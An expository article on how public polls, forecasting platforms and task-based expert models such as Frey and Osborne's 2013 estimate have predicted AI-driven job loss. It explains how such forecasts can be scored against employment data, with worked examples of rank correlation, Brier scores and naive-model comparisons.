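# Public forecasts and expert task-based models of AI job loss, compared with what happened

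## What the methods predict and how a prediction can be scored

Forecasts of job loss from artificial intelligence (AI) predict which occupations computers will take over and how many people will lose work. Some researchers poll the public or collect answers on a forecasting platform, a website where volunteers give probabilities and receive a score once the outcome is known. Others build a task-based model, in which they rate what machines can do with each task or ability in an occupation and combine the ratings into one figure. In the best-known model, from 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47 percent of US employment was at high risk of automation. Governments also publish employment projections, which account for technology along with the other things that affect the job market. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) projects employment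 ten years ahead, and researchers test most of the other forecasts against its counts of workers.

### One occupation, four answers

Frey and Osborne put telemarketers among the most automatable occupations, according to a review of the methods by the research group Epoch AI. AIJobWatch's *Telemarketers*, a page on a site that compiles such ratings, gives the score as 99 percent. To produce their scores, Frey and Osborne asked AI researchers whether machines could fully do the work of 70 occupations. They then extended the answers to all the others with a regression on nine variables from O*NET, the US government database that lists each occupation's tasks, skills and abilities. The AI researchers judged what was technically possible, not what employers would do. The score therefore means that a machine could almost certainly do a telemarketer's job, not that 99 percent of telemarketers will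 be out of work by 2033 or any other year.

Pollsters tend to ask about broader fields than telemarketing. YouGov asked Americans how AI would affect the number of jobs in 20 occupations, and the three where the most people expected a decrease were manufacturing, retail sales and customer service, which is the closest of the 20 to telemarketing. The forecasting platform Metaculus has no question about telemarketers either. The closest question in its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* is about people who sell services. In early December 2026, the median forecast was that their employment would fall 8.8 percent between 2025 and 2035.

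BLS projects that the number of telemarketers will fall 22 percent, from 67,400 in 2024 to 52,500 in 2034, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*. BLS also projects 6,500 job openings a year in the occupation, because employers will replace some of the people who leave.

These answers are compatible, because a machine may be able to do the whole job while most of the people who do it now still have that job in 2034.

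### Exposure and job loss

Much of the confusion about AI job loss comes from conflating four things. Exposure is the share of an occupation's work that AI could do or speed up. Automation of a task means that a machine does it, in whole or in part. Displacement means workers losing jobs, or not being hired, because machines do the work. Net employment change is the change in the number of workers over a period, for whatever reason. Researchers can read only net employment change directly from employment statistics and have to infer displacement.

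Exposure can be high while employment grows. Suppose 100 people review contracts, one contract each per day, and AI takes over half of the work in every review. Exposure is 50 percent. Each person can now review two contracts a day, and the price halves. If customers respond by ordering 150 reviews a day instead of 100, the trade needs 75 people and employment has fallen by a quarter. If they order 240, it needs 120 people and employment has risen by a fifth. In general,

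new employment ÷ old employment = growth in output ÷ growth in output per worker,

and an exposure score bears only on the second half of that fraction. There can be displacement in the growing case too. One firm might dismiss ten reviewers while its competitors take on thirty.

del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *AI and jobs*, describe the same mechanism in their review of the research, and add that it matters whether the machine replaces the worker or works alongside. Self-checkout machines replace cashiers, whereas an autopilot makes the pilot more valuable. Most exposure measures do not separate the two cases. A review from the think tank Brookings defines exposure as the likelihood that AI will augment or replace an occupation, which puts opposite outcomes for the worker under one number. The same review separates exposure from usage, meaning how much people in an occupation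 already work with AI. Several clerical occupations rank high on exposure and low on usage.

### Who "the public" and "the experts" are

The labels "public" and "expert" each cover people with quite different knowledge. For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel that the Pew Research Center recruits by random sampling of home addresses, and weighted the answers to match the adult population. Anyone can sign up to forecast on Metaculus, and nobody checks whether its users resemble the country's population. Its busiest question about occupations had 61 forecasters in December 2026. Five of the people forecasting there are professionals whom the company picked for their past scores.

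Superforecasters are people whose past forecasts, usually about geopolitics, have scored as unusually accurate. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 of them for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Most superforecasters had ranked in the top 2 percent in a given year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. Their ranking is evidence that they are good at estimating probabilities, but not that they have special knowledge of hiring.

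The "AI experts" in the Pew study were 1,013 authors and presenters from 21 AI conferences, on subjects that ranged from technical research to business, policy and ethics. They did not have to know about labor markets to be selected. Karger and colleagues did better by separating AI company staff, AI policy researchers and economists, but their 69 economists came mostly from research on AI, growth and technology. These surveys include few labor economists.

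The people who build exposure indices are yet another group, and they often have others do the rating, so an "expert" model can include a good deal of lay judgment. According to Epoch AI, two well-known indices from before ChatGPT rely partly on crowdsourced ratings, and one made for language models used ratings from hired annotators and GPT-4.

Forecasts can differ depending on who is asked. In the Pew study, 62 percent of the AI experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers over the next 20 years, compared with 33 percent of the public. But a group's median doesn't show how much its members disagree. On growth and employment, Karger and colleagues found much more disagreement within each group than between groups.

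### Four questions

A forecast of job loss can address four questions: which jobs, how many, how soon, and which workers. No method covers all four well.

| Method | Which jobs | How many | How soon | Which workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion poll | Direction only, for a short list | No | One loose horizon, often 20 years | Rarely |
| Forecasting platform | A short list | Percentage change | Fixed dates | A few groups, such as new graduates |
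| Task-based model | Nearly all occupations, ranked | Usually no | Usually no | Only when joined to data on who holds each job |
| BLS projections | Nearly all occupations | Yes | Ten years | No |

The indices in the task-based row rate occupations relative to one another. Epoch AI found that, among methods for predicting automation, only expert surveys gave explicit dates. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues object that the indices measure whether automation is feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely it is and how fast it happens. Metaculus compares its forecasts with the indices, which it says are typically not intended to predict the future.

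So it is a little unfair to score an index against job losses, since its builders may never have forecast any. But they did rank occupations by how open they are to automation, and that ranking can be compared with what happened. It is also reasonable to check how accurate the scores would have been as forecasts, because a great many people read them that way.

Poll percentages can also be misread as the size of a job loss. In the Pew survey, 48 percent of adults expected AI to mean fewer jobs for software engineers, while 24 percent expected more. These are shares of respondents, so the poll would show 100 percent expecting fewer jobs even if everyone expected the loss of exactly one. The Metaculus median for software developers does forecast size, a 10.4 percent fall by 2035. That forecast is very uncertain, as the middle half of the pooled forecast runs from a 32 percent fall to a 5 percent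 rise.

### Scoring a ranking

The natural score for an index is Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the ranking of occupations by exposure matches their ranking by employment lost. A value of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they have no relation, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Here is an example with five invented occupations.

| Occupation | Exposure score | Employment change | Rank by exposure | Rank by loss |
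|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −30% | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.8 | −5% | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.6 | −12% | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.4 | +4% | 4 | 4 |
| E | 0.1 | +15% | 5 | 5 |

When no ranks are tied, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an occupation's two ranks and n is the number of occupations. Only B and C have ranks that differ, by one each, so Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

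A correlation of 0.9 is an excellent score, but it doesn't measure how many jobs were lost. If every figure in the employment column were 40 percentage points higher, all five occupations would show growth and the correlation would still be 0.9. The correlation also gives an occupation of 2,000 people the same weight as one of two million.

Correlation can also show how closely indices agree with each other. In Epoch AI's comparison, the two AI-focused indices that agreed most closely shared only 8 percent of their variance, a correlation of about 0.28, so at least one of the two rankings must be substantially wrong.

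### Scoring a number

When a forecast gives a level of employment, the simplest score is the percentage error. A forecast of 70,000 jobs where the count turns out to be 95,000 is off by 25,000, or 26 percent of the true figure. To score many occupations at once, analysts average the sizes of the errors, ignoring whether each forecast was too high or too low. The result can depend heavily on whether they weight the average by employment. If one occupation has 1,000 workers and a 50 percent error, and another has 99,000 workers and a 2 percent error, the plain average is 26 percent and the weighted average is about 2.5 percent.

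A projection can also be close by luck. *Evaluating BLS labor force, employment, and occupation projections for 2000* (Stekler and Thomas, 2005) examined projections that BLS had published in 1989. BLS projected a labor force of 141.1 million in 2000, and the actual figure was 140.9 million. The error was small because the Census Bureau's population forecast was too low and the BLS forecast of the share of people in the labor force was too high, and the two errors offset each other. With the correct population figure, the projection would have been 3.8 million too high.

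### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is the standard tool for scoring probability forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast, a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance that an occupation would shrink scores 0.01 if it shrinks and 0.81 if it doesn't.

Squaring the errors penalizes overconfidence. Suppose seven of ten occupations shrink. A forecaster who said 90 percent for each of them gets an average score of 0.25, the same as someone who knows nothing and answers 50 percent every time. A forecaster who said 70 percent for each gets 0.21.

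Any forecaster can get a good Brier score on an easy question. Metaculus' *Will the U.S. employment to population ratio fall below 50% before 2027?* (2024) drew 106 forecasters, who together put the chance at 0.2 percent. If the answer is no, their Brier score will be a near-perfect 0.000004, but that will be little evidence of skill. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters who answered the same questions.

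Frey and Osborne's 0.99 for telemarketers cannot be scored with the same formula, because it is the probability that machines could do the job, and employment counts do not settle whether they could. Poll shares cannot be scored this way either, because 73 percent of adults expecting fewer cashiers does not mean there is a 73 percent chance of fewer cashiers.

### Beating a naive model

Each of these scores should be compared with the score of a naive model, a rule that takes no insight, such as "every occupation keeps its present share of jobs" or "the next twelve years will repeat the last twelve". If a forecast scores no better than the naive model, the work that went into it did not make it more accurate.

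BLS found that its projections for 2008 to 2018 correctly predicted the direction of change for 78 percent of occupations, and BLS's *Occupational Projections Evaluation* reports 86 percent of occupational groups for 2014 to 2024. These figures are hard to judge without knowing what share of occupations grew. If 80 percent grew, for example, predicting growth for every occupation would be right 80 percent of the time.

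Stekler and Thomas ran this kind of test on the 1989 projections. BLS's projection of the total labor force was much more accurate than a naive estimate built on 1988 participation rates, which missed by 6.1 million. But when they tested the participation rates of 14 separate age and sex groups, the unchanged 1988 rates came closer than BLS's projections in a majority of them. BLS got the direction of change right in nine of the 14, which chance could explain. They concluded that BLS had mostly done about as well as simple extrapolation. Forecasters of AI job loss also have to beat simple extrapolation, and many of the occupations they name were already shrinking.

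### Why the forecasts of 2013 are still open

Readers usually take the 47 percent estimate as a forecast for the two decades ending in 2033. As of late 2026, about thirteen of those twenty years have passed. Occupations do not shrink at a steady rate, so the forecast cannot be scored by checking whether thirteen twentieths of the predicted loss has happened. A forecaster quoted by Metaculus gives the example of photographic process workers, whose numbers halved between 2010 and 2015, after digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete.

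Even in 2033, a single end date will be a shaky basis for judging a forecast. Stekler and Thomas warn that if the target year falls in a recession, the size of the error reflects the recession as much as the forecast. They therefore prefer to test a forecast's directions and rankings, and its performance against a naive model. The occupational classification BLS uses also changed in 2010 and 2018. When BLS checked its projections for 2012 to 2022, it kept only the occupations whose codes matched one to one.

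Enough years have passed to check a forecast's pace. Suppose a forecast said an occupation would lose 40 percent of its jobs between 2013 and 2033, and it has lost 5 percent so far. It has been shrinking by about 0.4 percent a year, and would now have to shrink by more than 6 percent a year for the next seven years to meet the forecast. That could happen, as the photo labs show, but the forecast now depends on the decline speeding up sharply. The rankings can be tested sooner, because the occupations with high scores have already had thirteen years in which to do worse than the rest.

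## 2013 to 2018: the first task-based estimates

Before 2013, economists who studied computers and jobs mostly asked whether a task was routine, meaning that a programmer could write down rules for it. In 2003 David Autor and colleagues gave driving through city traffic as an example of a non-routine task. In 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves. Frey and Osborne (2013) concluded in *The Future of Employment* that whether a task was routine no longer determined whether a computer could do it. They argued that, with enough data, machines could already do almost any task that did not run into one of three engineering bottlenecks.

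Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely in the next decade or two to take over jobs that relied heavily on three abilities. Perception and manipulation covers finding and handling irregular objects, especially in cluttered places such as homes. Creative intelligence is the ability to come up with new and valuable ideas. Social intelligence covers negotiating, persuading and caring for people.

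### From 70 labels to 702 scores

Frey and Osborne judged the 70 occupations with a group of machine learning researchers, drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department. They read each occupation's O*NET task list and gave the occupation a 1 if they thought state-of-the-art equipment could do all of its tasks, assuming enough data was available, and a 0 otherwise. They labeled only the occupations they felt surest about. Cashiers, taxi drivers and accountants were among the 37 that got a 1, while physicians, lawyers and waiters got a 0. Other researchers later asked members of the public about the same 70 occupations.

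The nine O*NET variables that carried these labels over to other occupations were chosen to measure the three bottlenecks.

| Bottleneck | O*NET variables |
|---|---|
| Perception and manipulation | Finger dexterity, manual dexterity, work in cramped spaces |
| Creative intelligence | Originality, knowledge of fine arts |
| Social intelligence | Social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, assisting and caring for others |

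O*NET rates most of these by level. For manual dexterity, screwing in a light bulb is low, packing oranges into crates as fast as possible is medium, and open-heart surgery is high.

A classifier then turned an occupation's nine ratings into a single number, f, and converted that number into a probability:

probability of computerization = 1 / (1 + e^(−f)).

An f of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, an f of 3 gives 0.95 and an f of −3 gives 0.05. In ordinary logistic regression, f is a weighted sum of the ratings. Frey and Osborne preferred a Gaussian process, a more flexible method in which a rating can matter more at some levels than at others, or only in combination with another rating. It gives similar probabilities to occupations with similar ratings, and a probability near 0.5 to an occupation unlike any of the 70.

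They compared the methods by fitting each one to a random half of the 70 occupations and predicting the labels of the other half, repeating this a hundred times. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the Gaussian process scored 0.89 and logistic regression 0.83. This accuracy showed that the group had labeled occupations consistently enough for nine ratings to reproduce most of its labels. Because the test compared predictions only with the group's own labels, it could not show that those labels were right.

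Frey and Osborne computed a probability of automation for 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US employment. These included the 70 already labeled by hand, because the model allows for errors in the hand labels. Waiters, labeled 0 (not automatable), scored 0.94 because their ratings were closer to those of the automatable jobs. Surveyors, labeled 1 (automatable), scored 0.38. Telemarketers were not among the 70, so their famous score of 0.99 was extrapolated from data on other occupations.

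Frey and Osborne got 47 percent by calling an occupation high-risk if its probability of automation was at least 0.7, and counting everyone who worked in one in 2010. Another 19 percent of employment was in medium-risk occupations, with probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7, and 33 percent was in occupations below 0.3. The 47 percent therefore includes all carpenters (0.72) but no hotel maids (0.69). The method gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to a cutoff of 0.5 or 0.9. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, tried both and got 64 percent of jobs at 0.5 and 31 percent at 0.9.

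### "A decade or two"

Frey and Osborne claimed that these occupations were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. Their model includes none of these factors, nor any jobs that new technology might create.

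This is easy to miss because other passages in the paper read like a forecast. Frey and Osborne suggested treating the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with the high-scoring occupations likely to be automated relatively soon. Few occupations scored in the middle, so they described two waves of automation with a plateau in between. Coelli and Borland think the plateau is much more likely to be an artifact of the statistical model. A logistic model fitted to a nearly even split of ones and zeros tends to produce predictions close to zero or one, regardless of how robotics develops.

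By August 2019 the study had more than 4,100 citations. Other researchers had applied its scores to their own countries' job counts and arrived at about 35 percent for Finland and 59 percent for Germany. Writers often reported technical potential as predicted job loss, and not only in newspapers. Stephany and Lorenz (2021) say in the abstract of *The Future of Employment Revisited*, a careful paper about method, that Frey and Osborne estimated that half of US employment "will be automated" within 20 years. Robotics and Automation News also presented a later estimate of technical potential as a prediction in *OECD says automation will end 14 per cent of jobs* (2018), although the article quotes an OECD official's warning that the estimates were "subject to considerable uncertainty".

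### From 47 percent to 9

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had by then commissioned its own estimate. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) objected that machines take over tasks rather than occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave every bookkeeping clerk the same score, 0.98. But in a US survey of individual workers, only 24 percent of these clerks did their job without group work or face-to-face contact, which Arntz and colleagues considered hard to automate. Among retail salespeople, whom Frey and Osborne scored at 0.92, the share was 4 percent.

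Arntz and colleagues therefore scored workers one at a time. They used PIAAC, an OECD survey in which adults report what they do at work. PIAAC gave them only broad occupational groups, so each American in it could match several of Frey and Osborne's scores. They dealt with this in a loop:

1. Give all of a worker's possible scores equal weight.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the score from the worker's tasks, education, pay and other characteristics.
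3. Give more weight to the possible scores that lie close to the prediction, and fit the regression again.
4. Repeat until the weights stop changing.

The regression then predicted a score for each worker, and only 9 percent of US workers scored 0.7 or higher. Arntz and colleagues applied the same regression to 20 other countries. The results ranged from 6 percent in Korea and Estonia to 12 percent in Germany and Austria. An earlier estimate for Germany was 59 percent. The average for all 21 countries was also 9 percent.

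A small example shows how scoring workers separately can shrink the estimate so much. It has 100 bookkeeping clerks and 100 retail salespeople, and it uses the survey's shares of people in each job who work without group work or face-to-face contact. These people get an invented score of 0.8, and everyone else gets an invented score of 0.5.

| Scored by | Clerks at 0.7 or more | Salespeople at 0.7 or more | Share at high risk |
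|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 100 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 100% |
| Worker | 24 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 14% |

The average score has also fallen, from 0.95 to 0.54, but by much less than the share at high risk. The other 172 people still have a score of 0.5, but they are no longer counted because they are now below the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.5 would count all of them again.

Scoring workers individually can also add people to the high-risk count, because some workers in low-scoring occupations have unusually automatable jobs that an occupation-wide score misses. But in Arntz and colleagues' results, scores moved toward the middle from both ends, and few were above 0.7.

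The OECD's next estimate was somewhat higher. *Automation, skills use and training* (Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018) estimated that about 14 percent of jobs in 32 countries, or more than 66 million, had a probability of automation above 0.7 (IZA World of Labor, *Developed economies less likely to lose jobs to automation than previously reported*, 2018). It also scored individual jobs from PIAAC, but stayed closer to the Oxford workshop by using finer occupational codes and the same bottlenecks. The finer codes came from the survey's Canadian sample (Quintini, *Automation, Skills Use and Training*, conference presentation of the study, 2019).

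According to a press article reposted on beSpacific, another 32 percent of jobs scored between 0.5 and 0.7, a figure the headlines left out. With a cutoff of 0.5, the OECD's share would be 46 percent, against 64 percent for Frey and Osborne's scores. The ratio between the two estimates falls from more than three to one at the 0.7 cutoff to less than one and a half to one at 0.5, though the comparison is rough because the estimates cover different countries.

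Both OECD studies also build on the Oxford group's 70 labels, so they correct Frey and Osborne's estimate but don't independently check it. Arntz and colleagues did not intend their 9 percent as a forecast of job losses, because firms adopt technology slowly, workers switch to other tasks, and cheaper production can raise demand. They cite an estimate that computerization created 11.6 million jobs on net in 27 European countries between 1999 and 2010. An OECD follow-up, *What skills and abilities can automation technologies replicate* (2022), found that even in the occupations at highest risk, only 18 to 27 percent of the required skills and abilities were highly automatable.

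### The same experts, 45 percent or 12

Arntz and colleagues attributed their lower figure to the varied tasks of individual workers. Stephany and Lorenz suspected that the type of statistical model mattered more, and tested this with new data from Austria. Around the end of 2017, they surveyed 21 experts in machine learning and AI and 14 people from companies in fields such as construction, insurance and retail. They asked whether technology would replace the characteristic tasks of each of Austria's 100 most common occupations to a significant degree within ten years. They then linked the answers to the tasks of individual Austrian and German workers in PIAAC, as Arntz and colleagues had done with Frey and Osborne's scores.

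They analyzed these answers in two ways. In the yes/no version, they kept only the 45 occupations on which at least 75 percent of the experts agreed, and coded each as 1 for yes or 0 for no. In the fractional version, they assigned each occupation the share of experts who had said yes. General office clerks, with 75 percent saying yes, were therefore coded as 1 in the first version and 0.75 in the second. Accountants, with 63 percent, were excluded from the first and coded as 0.63 in the second.

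The yes/no version put 45 or 46 percent of Austrian workers at high risk, depending on the model. The fractional version put 12 percent at high risk, the same figure Arntz and colleagues had found for Austria with a fractional model. Both versions scored workers individually, so variation in workers' tasks cannot explain the difference. A model fitted to ones and zeros gives many predictions near 0 or 1, while one fitted to fractions keeps most predictions near the middle, so few reach the high-risk threshold of 0.7.

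The yes/no version used only the clear-cut occupations, but when Stephany and Lorenz relaxed the 75 percent rule toward a simple majority, its results moved only slightly toward the fractional ones. More importantly, their experts judged whether an occupation's tasks would change a lot, not whether machines could do the whole job, so their 45 percent should not be taken as confirmation of the 47 percent.

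Coelli and Borland also doubt that varied tasks explain the low estimate, but they attribute it to the data. PIAAC sorts workers into 39 broad groups, and a group that mixes occupations scored 0.98 with others scored 0.2 tends to get middling predictions. Whichever explanation is right, the share of jobs "at risk" depended heavily on technical choices that few readers of the headlines knew about. The ranking was more stable, and in the Austrian data the order of the broad occupational groups hardly changed between the two versions.

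### Problems with the 70 labels

The ranking still depends on the labels, which Coelli and Borland found hard to defend. Frey and Osborne did not explain how the group combined its members' opinions. The group labelled accountants a 1, meaning automatable, although their O*NET task list includes interviewing workers, advising management and designing accounting systems. Coelli and Borland think the group knew too little about what the jobs involved and may have shared a tendency among technologists to overrate their own field.

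They also object to the instruction to assume that enough data was available, because the group in effect left out the work of collecting information, which is a large part of many skilled jobs. O*NET rates 12 of the 13 non-routine cognitive occupations that got a 1 as average or higher for the importance and level of "getting information".

Coelli and Borland sorted the 70 occupations by the older distinction between routine and non-routine work.

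| Type of work | Labeled automatable | Labeled not automatable |
|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive, such as file clerks | 9 | 0 |
| Routine manual, such as sewing machine operators | 10 | 1 |
| Non-routine cognitive, such as lawyers | 13 | 24 |
| Non-routine manual, such as hairdressers | 5 | 8 |

Frey and Osborne labelled 19 of the 20 routine occupations 1 (automatable), compared with 18 of the 50 non-routine ones. Their labels largely reproduced the routine distinction they had set out to replace. This may be why Coelli and Borland found that, after accounting for how routine each job was, the scores added nothing useful to explaining employment growth from 2013 to 2018.

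Frey and Osborne treated dexterity as a bottleneck to automation, but in their results the average manual dexterity rating is higher in high-risk occupations (36) than in low-risk ones (22). Coelli and Borland found the same problem with simpler models, so they attribute it to the labels. The group had given a 1, for automatable, to sewing machine operators, sheet metal workers and electronics assemblers, who work with their hands all day, and a 0 to many managers and professionals, who do not. Across the 70 labelled occupations, dexterity had no clear relationship with the label, so the model had little basis in the data for treating it as protection against automation.

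### Why writing, programming and design looked safe

As a result, creative and social intelligence accounted for nearly all of the difference between jobs rated safe and jobs rated risky. Manual jobs tend to have low ratings for originality and persuasion, so they were rated highly automatable even when they involved difficult handling. Restaurant cooks scored 0.96, manicurists 0.95 and roofers 0.90. Yet Frey and Osborne said in the same paper that engineers were unlikely to fully solve perception and manipulation within a decade or two.

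Writers and authors scored low, at 0.038, as did developers of software applications (0.042), editors (0.055) and graphic designers (0.082). The 70 occupations the group labelled included none of these and no other computer occupation. The group did label fashion designers 0 and technical writers 1, but the model estimated the scores for programming entirely from other kinds of work. Frey and Osborne attributed the low scores of science and engineering jobs to the creative intelligence they require.

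They argued that creativity was a bottleneck because, although a computer can easily produce something new, it is hard to state what makes the result good precisely enough to put into a program. This assumes that someone has to write the standard down. But elsewhere in the paper they suggested that algorithms might avoid this requirement by learning from large databases of code to write programs that meet a human's specifications. They also wrote that the work of software engineers "may soon largely be computerisable", which is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.042.

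None of Frey and Osborne's nine variables measures how much material a machine could learn from, so having products that already filled large databases did not raise an occupation's estimated risk. Coelli and Borland point out that O*NET offered 246 characteristics, including writing, design and complex problem-solving, and that Frey and Osborne gave no detailed reason for choosing their nine. Adding writing, design and problem-solving might not have helped, because if Frey and Osborne had treated them as further signs of creative intelligence, the same occupations would have looked even safer.

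Not everyone in the 2010s ranked the jobs this way, as the Stephany and Lorenz survey shows.

| Occupation | Frey and Osborne's probability, 2013 | Austrian experts expecting significant replacement of tasks, 2017–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 0.97 | 90% |
| Heavy truck drivers | 0.79 | 79% |
| Cooks (restaurant cooks in the US data) | 0.96 | 3% |
| Waiters | 0.94 | 18% |
| Bakers | 0.89 | 19% |
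| Journalists | 0.11 | 27% |
| Graphic designers | 0.08 | about a third |
| Software developers (applications in the US data) | 0.04 | about a third |

The columns show answers to different questions, so only the order of the occupations is comparable. Both groups put cashiers and truck drivers near the top. However, the Austrian experts thought software developers and designers were more exposed than cooks, waiters or bakers, the reverse of the order in Frey and Osborne's model.

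In the preceding decades, computers had mostly replaced middle-income workers, while employment grew in high-income and low-income jobs. Frey and Osborne predicted from their ranking that this pattern would end, and that computers would now mainly replace people in low-skill, low-wage jobs. They wrote that these workers would have to acquire creative and social skills to avoid being replaced.

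## 2014 to 2017: the public and AI researchers judge the same jobs

Frey and Osborne based their estimate on yes/no labels that a small group in Oxford had given to 70 occupations. In early 2017, Walsh asked several hundred other people, both inside and outside the field of AI, about the same 70 occupations for *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017).

The AI experts were 200 authors from two leading AI conferences. The 101 robotics experts were conference authors and fellows of a professional society. The non-experts were readers of The Conversation, a news site where academics write for the public. All three groups said whether each occupation was at risk of automation in the next two decades. They also gave the years by which they thought there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a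 typical person.

| Group | Answers counted | Mean number of jobs at risk, out of 70 | Median | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 101 | 29.0 | 29 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
| AI experts | 200 | 31.1 | 33 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 473 | 36.5 | 37 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The non-experts expected more automation than the experts did, and expected it decades sooner. Chance could explain the small difference between the two expert groups, but not the difference between either of them and the non-experts. People within each group also disagreed a lot, with a standard deviation of 10 or 11 occupations, so probably more than a quarter of the AI experts judged more jobs at risk than the typical non-expert did. The latest dates in the table, the medians of 2109 and 2118, are less precise than they look. The last year on the answer sheet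 was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never", so these medians must depend on an assumption about what "after 2100" meant.

Walsh took the question about professions from *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which reported a 2012–2013 survey of 170 people working in AI. Their median date for a 50 percent chance was 2040, almost the same as that of Walsh's non-experts. Walsh suspected that the sample leaned toward enthusiasts. Its largest group, 72 people, came from a conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad human-level abilities, and people who work on building AGI may well expect it soon. Walsh's own experts, drawn from more general conferences, put the date more than 20 years later. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) also found that experts' forecasts varied with the conference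 surveyed. Of the three conferences it covered in 2018, the one on human-level AI had the attendees who gave the earliest dates.

### What the match at 37 shows

The non-experts' median was 37 occupations, the same number that the Oxford group had labeled automatable. There are several reasons not to read this match as evidence that the non-experts independently reached the same judgment as the experts.

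Walsh recruited the non-experts through an article about a computer program that had just beaten top poker players. The article then introduced Frey and Osborne's report and invited readers to test the "wisdom of the crowd" by taking the survey. Anyone who read to the end had read about the report before judging its occupations. They may have anchored on it, starting from its picture of the future and adjusting too little. The non-experts were also not a cross-section of the public, since 85 percent had at least an undergraduate degree and 40 percent reported an income of $100,000 or more.

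The questionnaire's layout may also have contributed to the public's result. Walsh showed the occupations ten at a time. The first page had the five that Frey and Osborne's model rated most automatable and the five it rated least, in random order, the next page had the next five from each end, and so on. A respondent who judged half of each page automatable would finish with 35, so the layout could have moved uncertain respondents toward that number. It can't explain the difference between the groups, because the experts saw the same pages and gave a lower count.

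The bigger problem is that people can choose the same number of jobs but very different ones. Two people who each pick 37 of 70 occupations must share at least 4 picks (37 + 37 − 70), and would share about 20 if they picked at random (37 × 37 / 70). Walsh published how many jobs people chose but not which ones, so readers cannot use his paper to calculate a rank correlation between the crowd's choices and either Frey and Osborne's scores or later job losses.

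The number of occupations respondents judged at risk may not reflect much thought about particular jobs. Those who gave later dates for machines matching people at most professions also tended to judge fewer occupations at risk. Walsh points out that these answers are consistent, but people would also answer this way if they applied a general feeling about how fast AI was moving to every question. The survey does show fairly well that this group of educated readers expected faster change than specialists did.

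### Other people's jobs and one's own

The best evidence of the wider public's views in these years is the Pew Research Center's *Public Predictions for the Future of Workforce Automation* (Smith, 2016), which is based on telephone interviews with 2,001 adults in the summer of 2015. Sixty-five percent said that robots and computers would definitely or probably do much of the work currently done by humans within 50 years. Yet 80 percent of workers thought their own job would definitely or probably still exist in its current form by then.

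These answers don't strictly contradict each other, because "much of the work" could mean a third of it. But most people seem to have expected automation to affect mainly other people's jobs. Only 11 percent of workers were concerned about losing their job to a machine or program, compared with 20 percent who worried about losing it to someone who would do it for less money and 26 percent who worried that their company was badly run. Among people in manual jobs, 17 percent were worried about machines, compared with 5 percent of other workers.

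Two years later, in May 2017, Pew asked 4,135 adults how likely it was that robots or computers would mostly replace each of seven specific jobs in the respondents' lifetimes (Smith and Anderson 2017, *Automation in Everyday Life*).

| Job | Very or somewhat likely |
|---|---|
| Fast food worker | 77% |
| Insurance claims processor | 65% |
| Software engineer | 53% |
| Legal clerk | 49% |
| Construction worker | 42% |
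| Teacher | 36% |
| Own job (workers only) | 30% |
| Nurse | 20% |

In a random sample of Americans, more people expected machines to replace software engineers than expected them to replace construction workers. Frey and Osborne, whose model is the best known, rated software developers as far safer than carpenters or roofers. The Austrian experts surveyed later in 2017 also thought software developers were more exposed than several manual occupations. Seven jobs are too few for a useful correlation, but on this comparison the public and the experts both differed from Frey and Osborne in the same direction.

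Nursing was the only one of the seven jobs that the public rated safer than workers rated their own. The seven jobs don't represent the whole economy, so it would not be fair to compare their average with the 30 percent figure for workers' own jobs. Pew's breakdown by industry allows a closer comparison. Among adults, 53 percent thought machines would replace software engineers, while 27 percent of information and technology workers thought machines would replace their own jobs. For teaching, the figures were 36 percent of adults and 18 percent of education workers. Health care shows no such gap, with 20 percent of adults expecting machines to replace nurses and 24 percent of health workers expecting it of their own jobs. Each industry contains many occupations, so this is a rough check, but it suggests that the gap exists only for some kinds of work. It could come from wishful thinking,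 or from workers knowing about parts of their job that outsiders don't see.

In *I Object, Your Honor* (2017), the technology policy think tank ITIF accused Pew of leading its respondents. Before asking about the seven jobs, Pew had people read a scenario in which advanced robots and computers "may be able to do most of the jobs" that humans do today, which probably raised the percentages. But the scenario can't fully explain the gap between people's forecasts for other people's jobs and for their own, because Pew had found a similar gap in 2015, when it used no scenario and asked workers about their own job first.

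The phrase "in your lifetime" is a harder problem for scoring because it gives the answers no common date to check them against. It might mean 60 years for a 20-year-old and 15 for a 70-year-old. Other questions set a time limit. Sixty-five percent of adults expected most stores to be fully automated within 20 years, by 2037, with little or no human interaction, and the same share expected robots or drones to make most city deliveries by then. But only 9 percent expected most vehicles on the road to be driverless within ten years.

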